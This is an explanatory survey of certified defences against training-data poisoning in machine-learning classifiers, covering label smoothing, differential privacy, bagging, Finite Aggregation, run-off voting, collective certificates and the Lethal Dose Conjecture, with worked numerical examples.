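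With two classes, the method flips each label independently with probability *q*, trains a classifier on the result and records its answer. The ideal vote takes the most common answer over all possible patterns of flips. If the winner's share is *p*, the verdict survives *r* wrong labels whenever

*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

The proof compares the noisy labels generated from the original labels with those generated from the corrupted ones. The more noise the method adds, the harder it is to tell the two apart, and the less a wrong label can shift the vote. At *q* = 0.5 a wrong label would have no effect, because the noise would erase all the information in the labels. But noise also makes the classifiers worse and narrows the winner's lead.

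With *q* = 0.3, a winning share of 99% certifies only four wrong labels. Certifying 65 requires a share within 10<sup>−20</sup> of 100%, and confirming such a share by sampling would require more than 10<sup>20</sup> trained classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a simple classifier, least-squares regression on fixed features. It computes a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features, and chooses one class if the sum is at least one half and the other otherwise. When the labels are flipped at random, the terms of the sum are independent, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of one half. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, although its definition involves randomness. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived a slower calculation that certifies about twice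 as many wrong labels for the same winning share.

On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker could reverse more than 99% of an undefended network's test predictions with at most 23 wrong labels per prediction. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 wrong labels. On the MNIST images of ones and sevens, Rosenfeld reports a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels flipped, enough that an undefended network did worse than guessing. Levine and Feizi's one-label voters later withstood over ten times as many wrong labels on those images.

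Other researchers have since certified robustness to label poisoning without adding noise. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derives exact certificates for single, sufficiently wide neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each label flip would narrow the gap between the winning answer and a rival, then apply the flips with the largest reductions first. They prove that this method closes the gap with the fewest possible flips.

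### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose records are in a data set, by limiting how much changing any one record can affect the probability of any outcome. A randomized learner satisfies the strict form, with parameter *ε*, if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. A weaker form also allows a small additional change, *δ*. The same limits apply when an attacker poisons a record, and Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this observation to derive a bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*.

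Applying the definition once per poisoned record shows that *r* records can multiply a probability by at most *e*<sup>*rε*</sup>. Suppose a learner with *ε* = 0.1 labels a message as spam in 88% of its training runs. Poisoning 14 records can raise the other 12% to at most 48.7%, so "spam" keeps its majority. With 15, the limit is 53.8%, so the majority is no longer guaranteed.

Ma and colleagues state the result in terms of the attacker's expected cost, which measures how far the trained model falls short of the attacker's goal. If the cost is never negative, the attacker must change at least ln(*τ*)/*ε* training records to reduce it by a factor of *τ*. At *ε* = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven changed records, and reducing it tenfold takes at least 24. The attacker can never bring a positive cost down to zero under the strict form, but might be able to under the weaker form.

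The protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned records grows. Ma and colleagues confirmed in experiments that their attacks became more effective with more poisoned records and with weaker privacy. With *ε* = 1, poisoning 100 of 1,598 wine samples was enough to push a private model towards rating a poor wine highly. Even their best attacks did less damage than the bound allowed. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it does not depend on how the learner works, or that stronger attacks may exist.

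Liu (2020) proved in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging* that bagging is itself differentially private, because its random draws partly hide each example. For *N* voters, Liu's formula gives *δ* = 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*Nk*</sup>. With *n* = 60,000 examples and *N* = 1,000 voters trained on *k* = 100 examples each, *δ* is 0.81, which is almost no protection. With one voter, *δ* is 0.0017, which is exactly the fraction of lists that contain a given example. The poisoning certificate can use the one-voter figure because the certificate concerns the share of lists that produce each answer, whereas a privacy guarantee must cover everything all 1,000 voters reveal together.

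Jia and colleagues compared bagging with the older label-smoothing and privacy methods on the MNIST ones and sevens. Against 50 poisoned images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while the other two had 0%. The comparison extended label smoothing beyond its original purpose by randomizing every pixel as well as every label. An image and its label together contain 785 values, so certifying against even one arbitrarily altered image meant certifying against 785 changed values. The privacy method used *ε* = 0.3, so 50 changes reduced its lower bound on accuracy by a factor of *e*<sup>15</sup>, or more than three million. The experiment shows that bagging is well suited to defending against attackers who replace whole examples, but it isn't evidence that label smoothing is weak when only labels can change.

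*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single pair of *ε* and *δ* with a curve that gives the smallest valid *δ* for every *ε*. The curve keeps information that a single pair discards, so it gives stronger certificates for individual predictions. It also lets a designer combine random training with random noise on the test input, so that the certificates cover an attacker who both poisons the training data and adds a trigger to the test input.

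*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random subsampling with noise on the examples, their labels and the test input. It groups subsamples that an attack affects equally to measure how far the attack can shift the resulting distribution. The original bagging certificate is a special case. The method can account for an attacker who may change each image only slightly, whereas bagging alone treats any changed image as completely corrupted. It covers replaced examples but not inserted or deleted ones.

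### Certainty, strength and cost

Bagging can certify larger attacks than partition aggregation when each voter learns from the same amount of data. The table applies the two theorems to MNIST with 50 images per voter, assuming that all the voters agree, which gives the largest possible radii. The bagging figures include the loss from estimating the shares.

| | Partition aggregation, 1,200 voters | Bagging, 1,000 voters |
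|---|---|---|
| Images used in training, counting repeats | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Largest radius, insertions only | 600 | 815 |
| Largest radius, deletions only | 600 | 3,843 |
| Largest radius, alterations only | 300 | 783 |
| Chance that any of 10,000 certificates is wrong | none | at most 0.1% |

The partition certificate allows for an attacker who aims each poisoned image at a different voter, and it counts each alteration twice. When the subsets are drawn at random, the attacker can't aim this way. Several poisoned images often land in the same subset, where the extra ones don't help the attacker, while other subsets contain none.

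Training takes similar compute in this example, but bagging needs a large sample of voters even when there is little data. On CIFAR-10, bagging with 1,000 voters and 500 images per voter processes ten times as many images as the training set contains, while partition aggregation processes each image once. Rosenfeld and colleagues' label method avoids training a sample of voters, but this shortcut works only for a least-squares classifier on fixed features.

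A deterministic certificate covers the vote that the service actually runs, even if the attacker knows everything about it, whereas a sampled certificate covers the ideal vote and can fail without the service detecting it. A failure probability of 0.1% across 10,000 predictions may be acceptable in exchange for a larger radius, as long as the attacker cannot predict the draws. For designers who cannot rely on that, *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with a hash-based rule.

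## How can the same training data support a stronger guarantee?

The certificate for partition aggregation uses only the vote count on a single input. It does not account for which voters share training data, what a voter would answer if its first choice were ruled out, or whether the same poison must also change predictions on other inputs. In 2022 and 2023, researchers used this information to certify predictions against larger attacks without collecting more data. Finite Aggregation changes how training data are assigned to voters, Run-Off Election changes how votes are counted, and collective certificates bound how many predictions in a set a single attack can change.

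### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues begin with the number of parts, *k*, that partition aggregation would use, and add a second number, *d*.

1. Hash each training example into one of *kd* small pieces.
2. Copy each piece to *d* of the *kd* voters, by a fixed rule that gives every voter exactly *d* pieces.
3. Train the voters, each of which now learns from about 1/*k* of the data.
4. Return the most common answer.

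Each voter trains on as much data as it would under partition aggregation, and the two methods are the same when *d* = 1. The copying rule sends piece *j* to the voters numbered *j* plus each of *d* fixed offsets, wrapping around to the first voter after the last.

With *k* = 3 and *d* = 3 there are nine pieces and nine voters. If the offsets are 0, 1 and 2, piece 1 goes to voters 1, 2 and 3, and piece 9 goes to voters 9, 1 and 2. Each voter learns from a third of the data. A poisoned example now reaches three voters instead of one, but there are three times as many voters, so it reaches the same share of them. The guarantee can still be stronger because the attacker can't pick any three voters he likes. They must share a piece, and some of them may be of little use to him.

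Suppose the nine voters classify a photograph. Voters 1, 4 and 7 answer "dog", "deer" and "horse", and the other six answer "cat". Ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically, and "cat" has a margin of 5 over each rival. With a spread of 3, the counting rule needs a margin of 6 to certify the prediction against one poisoned example, so it cannot do so here. But one poisoned example can affect only three neighbouring voters, which always include exactly one of voters 1, 4 and 7, so it can take at most two votes from "cat". The attacker's best result is a 4–4 tie between "cat" and "dog", which "cat" wins, so the certified radius is one. If three voters trained on separate thirds of the same data split 2 to 1 for "cat", a single poisoned example could reverse the result.

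The general certificate assigns each piece a damage score against each rival. Each voter that receives the piece adds 2 to the score if it currently votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third answer, and 0 if it already votes for the rival. Each number is the most that an attacker who controls the voter can narrow the gap. The verdict cannot change after *r* examples are inserted or deleted if, for every rival, the *r* highest scores add up to no more than the winner's margin over that rival. This calculation is still conservative, because it counts a voter twice if it receives two poisoned pieces, even though the voter has only one vote.

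This rule also limits how much copying can help. If the winner leads a rival by a share *g* of all the votes, the average damage score is *d*(1 + *g*) and the margin is about *kdg*. The highest scores are at least as large as the average, so the radius cannot exceed *kg*/(1 + *g*). Partition aggregation with the same lead certifies about *kg*/2. For *k* = 50 and a lead of 36%, copying could raise the radius from 9 to at most 13. If the vote is unanimous, both formulas give 25 for the same *k*, because every voter the attacker reaches then adds 2 to the damage score.

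Wang and colleagues' 2022 results fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, certified accuracy against ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. Against 20 changes, which only a nearly unanimous vote can withstand, it rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the German traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

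They also applied the ordinary counting rule and their own certificate to the same voters, which separates the effect of the better calculation from the effect of retraining. On MNIST with *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, the new certificate increased the radius for 58% of the test images, by an average of 18 changes. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, it increased the radius for 38%, by an average of just over one change. Small values of *d* made little difference, and in a few cases certified accuracy fell slightly below that of partition aggregation.

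If the copying is random and *d* grows without limit, Finite Aggregation becomes a form of bagging in which each example enters each training set with probability 1/*k*. The usual certificates for bagging use only the overall vote shares. Wang and colleagues proved one for this limiting case that also uses the answers of the voters trained on a particular example. Computing that certificate exactly would take an impossible number of voters, but Finite Aggregation is a version that a designer can run and certify without sampling error.

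They also compared published results for partition aggregation and random subsampling on CIFAR-10. Partition aggregation certified more than 46% of images correctly against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Random subsampling certified less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively, with a 0.1% chance of error. The studies defined the attacker somewhat differently, but the comparison suggests that bagging does not necessarily do better on difficult images, even though it allows larger radii when the vote is unanimous.

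### Run-Off Election

Partition aggregation ignores the second preferences of voters whose answer loses. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses them in a second round of voting. A neural network usually scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score, so its scores also show which of any two labels it ranks higher.

1. Each voter names its top label, and the two labels with the most votes advance.
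2. Each voter chooses whichever of those two labels it scores higher, and the label with more votes wins.

Consider seven voters trained on separate parts of the data:

| Voters | First choice | Cat or dog? | Cat or deer? | Cat or horse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 and 5 | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| 6 | deer | cat | deer | cat |
| 7 | horse | cat | cat | horse |

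In an ordinary vote, "cat" gets three votes and "dog" gets two, so one poisoned example can reverse the result. In a run-off between the two, voters 6 and 7, who had voted for neither, both prefer "cat", so "cat" wins by 5 to 2. The attacker now needs at least two poisoned examples to change the result.

The 5–2 result alone does not determine the radius. Suppose voters 4 and 5 prefer "deer" to "cat" and everything else stays the same. "Cat" still beats "dog" 5 to 2, but a single poisoned example can now change the system's answer to "deer". The attacker poisons voter 1 so that it ranks "deer" first. In the first round, "cat", "deer" and "dog" then have two votes each, and the alphabetical tie-break eliminates "dog", the original runner-up. "Deer" then beats "cat" 4 to 3, with votes from voters 1, 4, 5 and 6.

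A valid certificate must therefore cover every way of removing the winner in either round. To eliminate "cat" in the first round, the attacker must get two rivals ahead of it. To defeat it in the second, he must find a rival that both reaches the second round and beats "cat" there. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the minimum number of poisoned examples for each route:

- *n*<sub>1</sub> is the smallest number that could put two rivals ahead of the winner in the first round, over all pairs of rivals.
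- *n*<sub>2</sub> is the smallest number that could make one rival win the second round. For each rival, they calculate how many examples it needs to overtake the runner-up in the first round and how many it needs to beat the winner head to head, and take the larger of the two.

They take the larger number instead of the sum because the same poisoned example can help in both rounds, as it did for "deer". The certified radius is one less than the smaller of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>. With the preferences in the table, both are 2, so the radius is 1. With the changed preferences, *n*<sub>2</sub> falls to 1, so the radius falls to zero.

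For voters on separate parts, the head-to-head numbers come from the ordinary counting rule. Putting two rivals ahead at once is harder to analyse because the attacker must split votes between them. Each vote moved from the winner to one rival narrows that rival's gap by two and the other's by one. If two rivals each need to make up six votes, switching three voters is enough for one of them, but four are needed for both. Rezaei and colleagues find the minimum by dynamic programming, solving the problem for small gaps first and using those results for larger ones. They also derive bounds for a run-off among voters trained by Finite Aggregation.

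Adding a run-off to partition aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on the traffic signs, without training more networks. The run-off helped most against large attacks. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, it certified more images against 15 or more changes than Finite Aggregation did with *d* = 32, with 1/32 of the training.

A run-off can slightly reduce accuracy on clean data and certified accuracy against small attacks, because a voter whose first choice was neither finalist may choose poorly between them. On the traffic signs with *k* = 100 and *d* = 16, adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation reduced certified accuracy from 48.19% to 48.00% against five changes, but raised it from 18.92% to 22.30% against 25 changes.

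The two methods can be combined because one changes the training sets and the other changes the count. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, with *d* = 32 in the last two columns:

| Examples inserted or deleted | Partition aggregation | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with a run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.07% | 61.31% | 62.56% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 52.55% |
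| 15 | 33.46% | 36.03% | 38.83% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% | 21.97% |

Extra computation can also be used to improve each voter. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested training *d* networks on each separate part with different random seeds and averaging their scores to cast one vote. A poisoned example still affects only one vote. With 32 networks per part and a run-off, this method had a certified accuracy of 47.61% against 20 changes on CIFAR-10, nearly 28 points above Finite Aggregation. The run-off can't explain most of that difference, because it added at most 3.70 points to the averaged voters on CIFAR-10. Averaging alone doesn't easily explain it either. Doubling the networks per part from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy from 27.47% to 47.61% on CIFAR-10, but added less than half a point on the traffic signs. The smaller gain with 16 networks is therefore a safer estimate of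 the method's benefit.

### Collective certificates

Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election certify each prediction separately. Chen and colleagues instead ask how many predictions in a fixed set could change under a single poisoned training set.

Suppose four voters, trained on separate parts, classify two photographs of cats:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | cat | cat | dog | horse |
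| Photograph B | dog | horse | cat | cat |

"Cat" wins both votes with a margin of 1, so each has a certified radius of zero. An attacker who can insert one example can overturn A by poisoning voter 1 or 2, and B by poisoning voter 3 or 4. Poisoning voter 3 or 4 can only produce a tie on A, which "cat" wins alphabetically, and the same is true of voters 1 and 2 on B, so no single example can overturn both. Separate certificates guarantee neither prediction, but a collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays the same, though which one depends on the attacker. With two poisoned examples, the attacker could overturn both.

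For larger sets, Chen and colleagues express the attacker's best plan as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For bagging with *N* training examples and an attacker who may alter *r* of them, they define:

- *P<sub>i</sub>* = 1 if the attacker alters example *i*, and 0 otherwise
- *A<sub>g</sub>* = 1 if at least one altered example is in voter *g*'s training set, and 0 otherwise
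- *V<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) = the number of votes for answer *y* on input *j* before the attack

The attacker controls every voter with *A<sub>g</sub>* = 1. On input *j*, the current winner *c* may therefore fall to

*V<sub>j</sub>*(*c*) − (the number of controlled voters that answered *c*)

and a rival *y* may rise to

*V<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) + (the number of controlled voters that did not answer *y*).

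The prediction on *j* can change if some rival's highest total exceeds the winner's lowest, or equals it when the rival would win the tie. The program is then:

maximise the number of inputs *j* whose prediction can change,

subject to *P*<sub>1</sub> + … + *P<sub>N</sub>* ≤ *r*, with every *P<sub>i</sub>* equal to 0 or 1.

If the maximum is *M*\* out of *M* inputs, at least *M* − *M*\* predictions must stay the same. No larger number can be guaranteed without knowing more about how the voters work. When applied to a single input, the program gives the best ordinary certificate possible from the same information. When applied only to the inputs that the system classifies correctly, it gives a lower bound on accuracy after the attack.

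The attacker can change the prediction for photograph A if *A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub> is 1, and for photograph B if *A*<sub>3</sub> or *A*<sub>4</sub> is 1. At most one of the four can be 1, so the attacker can change at most one prediction.

Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Trying every plan is impractical even for modest systems, since with 50 voters and a budget that reaches ten of them, there are about ten billion sets of voters to check. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test inputs into small groups, solve the program for each group and add up the results. This lets the attacker use his whole budget again on each group, so it may overstate the damage but never understates it. With one input per group, this is the ordinary method of counting separate certificates.

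One experiment compared separate and collective certificates on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 50 voters trained on disjoint parts of the data. Against ten changes to the training data, separate certificates guaranteed that 5,320 predictions would stay the same. Collective certificates computed for groups of images raised this to 5,912, and the number guaranteed to be both unchanged and correct rose from 4,705 to 5,113. Since the voters were the same in both cases, the whole gain came from treating the ten changes as one budget shared across the images in a group. Computing one certificate for all 10,000 images at once guaranteed only 5,435 unchanged predictions, because the solver ran out of time and returned a looser bound.

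The benefit tends to shrink as the attack grows. On Electricity, a two-class data set, with 20 voters and one poisoned example, the collective certificate cut the number of predictions at risk from 142 to 85, or 40%. With five poisoned examples, the reduction was 24%. An attacker who can poison more examples can choose from more combinations of voters, and is more likely to find one that overturns most of the vulnerable predictions together.

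### Hash bagging

The same analysis shows a weakness in ordinary bagging when the attacker knows the random draws. If a few examples together reach more than half of the voters, an attacker who alters them can change every prediction. On Bank, a two-class data set with 35,211 training examples, Chen and colleagues gave each of 20 voters a random 5% of the data. An average example reaches one voter, but roughly ten examples would reach six or more by chance. The collective certificate guaranteed 4,449 of 10,000 predictions at a budget of one and none at a budget of two.

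Hash bagging prevents this by limiting how many voters learn from each example. Suppose the designer wants *G* voters that each learn from about *K* of the *N* examples. A hash function divides the data into *N*/*K* parts, rounded down, and each part trains one voter. If this gives fewer than *G* voters, another hash function divides the same data differently, and this repeats until there are *G*.

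With six examples, three voters and three examples per voter, the first hash function divides the examples into two parts of about three each, which train two of the voters. A second hash function divides all six examples again, and one of its parts trains the third voter. An example can reach at most one voter from each division, so the spread is 2. An altered example counts twice in each division, as it does in partition aggregation.

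The limit also makes the integer program smaller. The solver can choose which of the *G* voters the attacker controls, with a cap for each division, instead of choosing among all *N* training examples. On Bank, hash bagging guaranteed 9,718 predictions at a budget of one and 9,209 at a budget of two. Its accuracy on clean data was about the same as that of ordinary bagging.

When *GK* = *N*, a single division of the data supplies all the voters, so hash bagging is identical to partition aggregation. The certified results were best at exactly this point, whether the experiments varied the number of voters or the amount of data per voter. Hash bagging improves on ordinary bagging and lets designers choose *G* and *K* freely, but its overlapping training sets did no better than a plain partition.

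### What the improvements cost

Voting is already an expensive defence. As *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out, a designer may have to train and store thousands of models and run every one of them for each prediction. The improvements add very different amounts to this cost:

| | Finite Aggregation | Run-Off Election | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
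| Networks to train | *kd* | *k* | *k* |
| Networks to run on each input | *kd* | *k* | *k* |
| Extra calculation | adding up damage scores | bounds for both rounds | an integer program over the test set |
| What it certifies | each prediction | each prediction | how many predictions in a fixed set survive |
| Gain over partition aggregation on CIFAR-10, in percentage points | up to 3.87 (2022) | up to 3.14 (2023) | 4.08 against ten changes (2022) |

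The last two columns assume voters trained on separate parts of the training data. The collective gain is not directly comparable with the others, because it comes from giving the attacker one budget for the whole test set.

With *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, Finite Aggregation needs 38,400 networks for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues trained the voters for a run-off in about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. A run-off is the natural first choice when computing power is limited, provided the voters' scores are available. A collective certificate adds no networks, but Chen and colleagues allowed the solver two seconds per prediction, which could take more than five hours for 10,000 images. It suits operators who want to know how much damage one attack could do to a batch of decisions, but a person affected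 by one decision needs a separate certificate for it.

### Later work

Several later papers extend partition aggregation to new tasks or strengthen the voters. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) extends the method to conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify robustness to more wrong labels by analysing the voters themselves.

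Gosch and colleagues (2026) make better use of each part of a citation network. When they divided the links in Cora-ML among more than 50 parts, each part had almost no connected papers left. The resulting vote was less accurate than a simple neural network that ignores links, which poisoned links cannot affect. A certificate against poisoned links is therefore useful only if the vote is more accurate than that neural network.

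The solution is for each voter to add plausible links to its own part. It trains a network on that part, predicts the class of every paper, and links the papers it most confidently places in the same class. It then trains again on the denser network. As when voters predict missing labels, a poisoned link can still affect only one vote. This raised accuracy on clean data to about 76%, enough to give useful certificates with as many as 800 parts.

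When labels were missing, it worked better to spread the known labels along the links first and train a neural network afterwards, because a neural network has little to learn from with only about ten labels per part. Both techniques assume that linked papers usually belong to the same class, and Gosch and colleagues expect networks whose links don't follow this pattern to need different techniques. Inventing links takes too much computation for very large networks, but the method for labels scales to them.

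## How much poisoning can any voting scheme tolerate?

Finite Aggregation, run-offs and collective certificates each raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three or four percentage points. Such small gains could mean that no one has found the right method yet, or that existing methods are near a limit no defence can pass. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if even the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a defence that trains on *N* examples can tolerate at most about *N*/*n* poisoned ones.

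Here "about" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on *N* or *n*. If no learner could recognise spam from fewer than 10,000 reports, a mail service with 90,000 reports could withstand on the order of nine false ones, whatever defence it used. This is because a random draw of *n* examples from data that contain *N*/*n* poisoned ones includes one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs *n* clean examples cannot count on getting them. The tolerable share of poison is therefore about 1/*n*, however large the data set, and tasks that take more data to learn are easier to poison.

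### The conjecture and its proved cases

The formal statement is about a single test input. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the right answer with at least a fixed probability. Then, for every learner and every number *N* of training examples, some attack changes at most a constant times *N*/*n* examples on average and makes the learner no more likely to be right than a random guess. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. The statement applies only to learners that depend on their data, because poisoning can't affect a program that always answers "spam".

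Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three artificial tasks. In the easiest, the learner already knows which items belong together and only has to learn each group's label. Suppose a perfect feature extractor has sorted 10,000 photographs of 100 species into 100 piles. After 69 randomly chosen labels, the learner has an even chance of having seen one from any given pile. In general, the number of labels it needs is proportional to the number of classes.

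The attacker picks one of the 100 labels at random and swaps it with the correct label throughout the data. A learner that relies only on the data now treats each of the two labels as it previously treated the other. Its chance of giving the correct answer therefore equals its earlier chance of giving the randomly picked one, which averages exactly 1 in 100. The swap relabels about 200 photographs, or 2% of the data. With more classes, the learner would need more labels and the attacker would have to change a smaller share of them.

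The hardest task is pure memorization, such as learning a staff directory in which one person's department gives no clue to anyone else's. If 50,000 entries cover 1,000 people, each person appears about 50 times. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random entries before it is likely to have seen a particular person, and an attacker needs to alter only that person's 50 or so entries.

In the third task, each class is a round cloud of points, and a test point's correct class is the one with the nearest centre. When a second centre is almost as close, the learner needs many clean examples to tell which is nearer, and the attacker needs correspondingly few poisoned ones to mislead it.

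A more general argument uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose two possible distributions of the data require different answers and are a distance *δ* apart. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least *τ*/*δ* examples to tell them apart, where *τ* measures how reliably it must do so. They also prove that an attacker can make *N* examples from one distribution look exactly like *N* examples from the other by changing *δN* of them on average. With *δ* = 0.01 and *τ* = 0.5, the learner needs at least 50 examples, and the attacker can disguise a set of 50,000 by changing about 500. Inspecting the data would not reveal the attack, because the other distribution could have produced the same data without one.

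A lemma in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) covers a task with *d* separate unknowns and an attacker who controls a share *η* of the data, with *η* below 1/*d*. In the worst case, the expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least √(*dη*)/16, and collecting more data does not help if the share of poison stays the same.

For photographs or text, the conjecture remains unproved and gives no numerical limit. Researchers can only estimate *n* from the best learner found so far, and a better learner would raise the limit. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may also exaggerate the threat to a whole test set, because different test inputs may require different poison and one poisoned data set may not be able to affect them all.

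### How close partition aggregation comes

Dividing *N* examples into parts of size *n* gives *N*/*n* voters. If the winner leads by a share *g* of the votes, the certified radius is about *gN*/(2*n*), so a 50% lead gives about *N*/(4*n*). If the conjecture is true, and the voters use the most data-efficient learner and keep a steady lead, then partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation. Under these conditions, new ways of assigning data or counting votes can improve only the constant, and any larger gain must come from voters that learn from fewer examples.

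Wang and colleagues tested this by training voters with AutoAugment, a published set of rules for distorting training images to add variety. On CIFAR-10, the new voters matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as many images, which allowed twice as many voters. The vote then withstood about twice as many poisoned examples at similar certified accuracy. On the German traffic signs, the voters needed only a quarter to a third of the images, and the size of the attack the vote could withstand more than tripled. Rules designed for other image collections also worked, so the gain did not depend on tuning the rules to the data.

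A nearest-neighbour defence from Jia and colleagues had seemed to do much better than partition aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by hand-designed features that record edge directions. Wang and colleagues gave the same features to the voters in a partition and let a voter abstain when no training image was close enough to the test image. The vote then withstood about as much poison as the nearest-neighbour defence, which suggests that the advantage came from the features.

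### Counting the flips each voter needs

The ordinary certificate assumes that one wrong label can change a voter's answer. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, drops this assumption. It starts from the smallest number of label flips that would make each voter give each possible answer, then finds the fewest flips that would change the result of the vote.

Suppose three voters choose among "cat", "dog" and "horse", with ties going to the label that comes first alphabetically:

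| Voter | Current answer | Flips needed for "dog" | Flips needed for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | cat | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | horse | 3 | 0 |

"Cat" wins by 2 to 1. The ordinary certificate covers no wrong labels, since switching one "cat" voter to "horse" would reverse the result. But that switch takes at least 11 flips. Making "dog" win takes only nine, although it currently has no votes. Switching voter 1 takes six flips and switching voter 3 takes three, which gives "dog" two votes to one for "cat". No attack with eight flips works, so the certified radius is eight. The attack that needs the fewest flips uses a voter and a rival answer that the ordinary worst case ignores, so EnsembleCert needs the flip counts for every voter and every answer.

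For larger votes, the calculation is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to reach a target value with the least total weight. Changing a voter's answer takes a known number of flips and narrows the gap between the winner and a chosen rival by one or two votes. The program looks for the set of changes that puts the rival ahead with the fewest flips. It can ignore the other answers, because if one of them won instead, the search with that answer as the rival would find an attack that needs no more flips. The running time for each rival grows with the square of the number of voters.

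A second method, ScaLabelCert, calculates how many labels an attacker must flip to change a prediction. It applies to extremely wide neural networks. As a network's width grows without limit, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which scores a new input by adding up the training labels, each weighted by its influence on that input. Suppose five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the winning score in a two-class problem. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. Flipping the largest reduces the total from 15 to 5, and flipping the second largest as well reduces it to −3, so the attacker needs two flips. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples, because relabelling could also change the weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this for one type of model by using such strong regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from following individual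 examples too closely, that the weights no longer depend on the labels.

Their main results challenge the practice of dividing the data into very many parts:

| Data | Parts | Median certified label flips |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

With ten parts, the ordinary certificate could never cover more than five flips. The medians include only test images that the vote classifies correctly, so they are not comparable with medians over a whole test set. Levine and Feizi's medians include misclassified images and were still higher, at 392 with 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10 and 485 with 1,200 parts on MNIST. Both groups used the same pretrained features. The new results therefore show that heavy partitioning can waste the robustness of a particular kind of voter, but not that ten of these voters beat the best known vote of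 1,000.

The trend also depends on strong regularisation. The CIFAR-10 results in the table use a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 0.01, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts, and the trend reversed at a penalty between 1 and 5. The certificates cover only label flips, and they are approximate for real networks of finite width, although the error shrinks as the width grows. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. At the slower rate, 10,000 images would take about two weeks without parallel computing.

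Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data, and these did significantly better than votes of the same kind of model. On the MNIST images of ones and sevens, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of label flips that reduced the best ensemble, which had ten parts, to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas the ordinary certificate for a vote of 1,000 models cannot cover more than 500 flips.

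### Do the two results conflict?

The conjecture limits what any defence can tolerate, but it allows methods other than voting to approach that limit. Even if a vote is within a constant factor of the best defence, a single model could tolerate several times as much poison. A method would contradict the conjecture if its tolerance grew faster than *N*/*n* as the data set grew. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mostly varied the number of parts while keeping the data set fixed, so their experiments do not test this.

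A rough calculation suggests that the two results fit together. Suppose every voter is about as robust as the conjecture allows. With *k* parts, each voter learns from *N*/*k* examples and tolerates about *N*/(*kn*) flips. To reverse a unanimous vote, the attacker must change about half the voters, which takes

(*k*/2) × *N*/(*kn*) = *N*/(2*n*)

flips. The number of parts cancels out. A single model trained on everything would tolerate about *N*/*n* flips, twice as many, because an attacker facing a vote can leave half of the voters alone.

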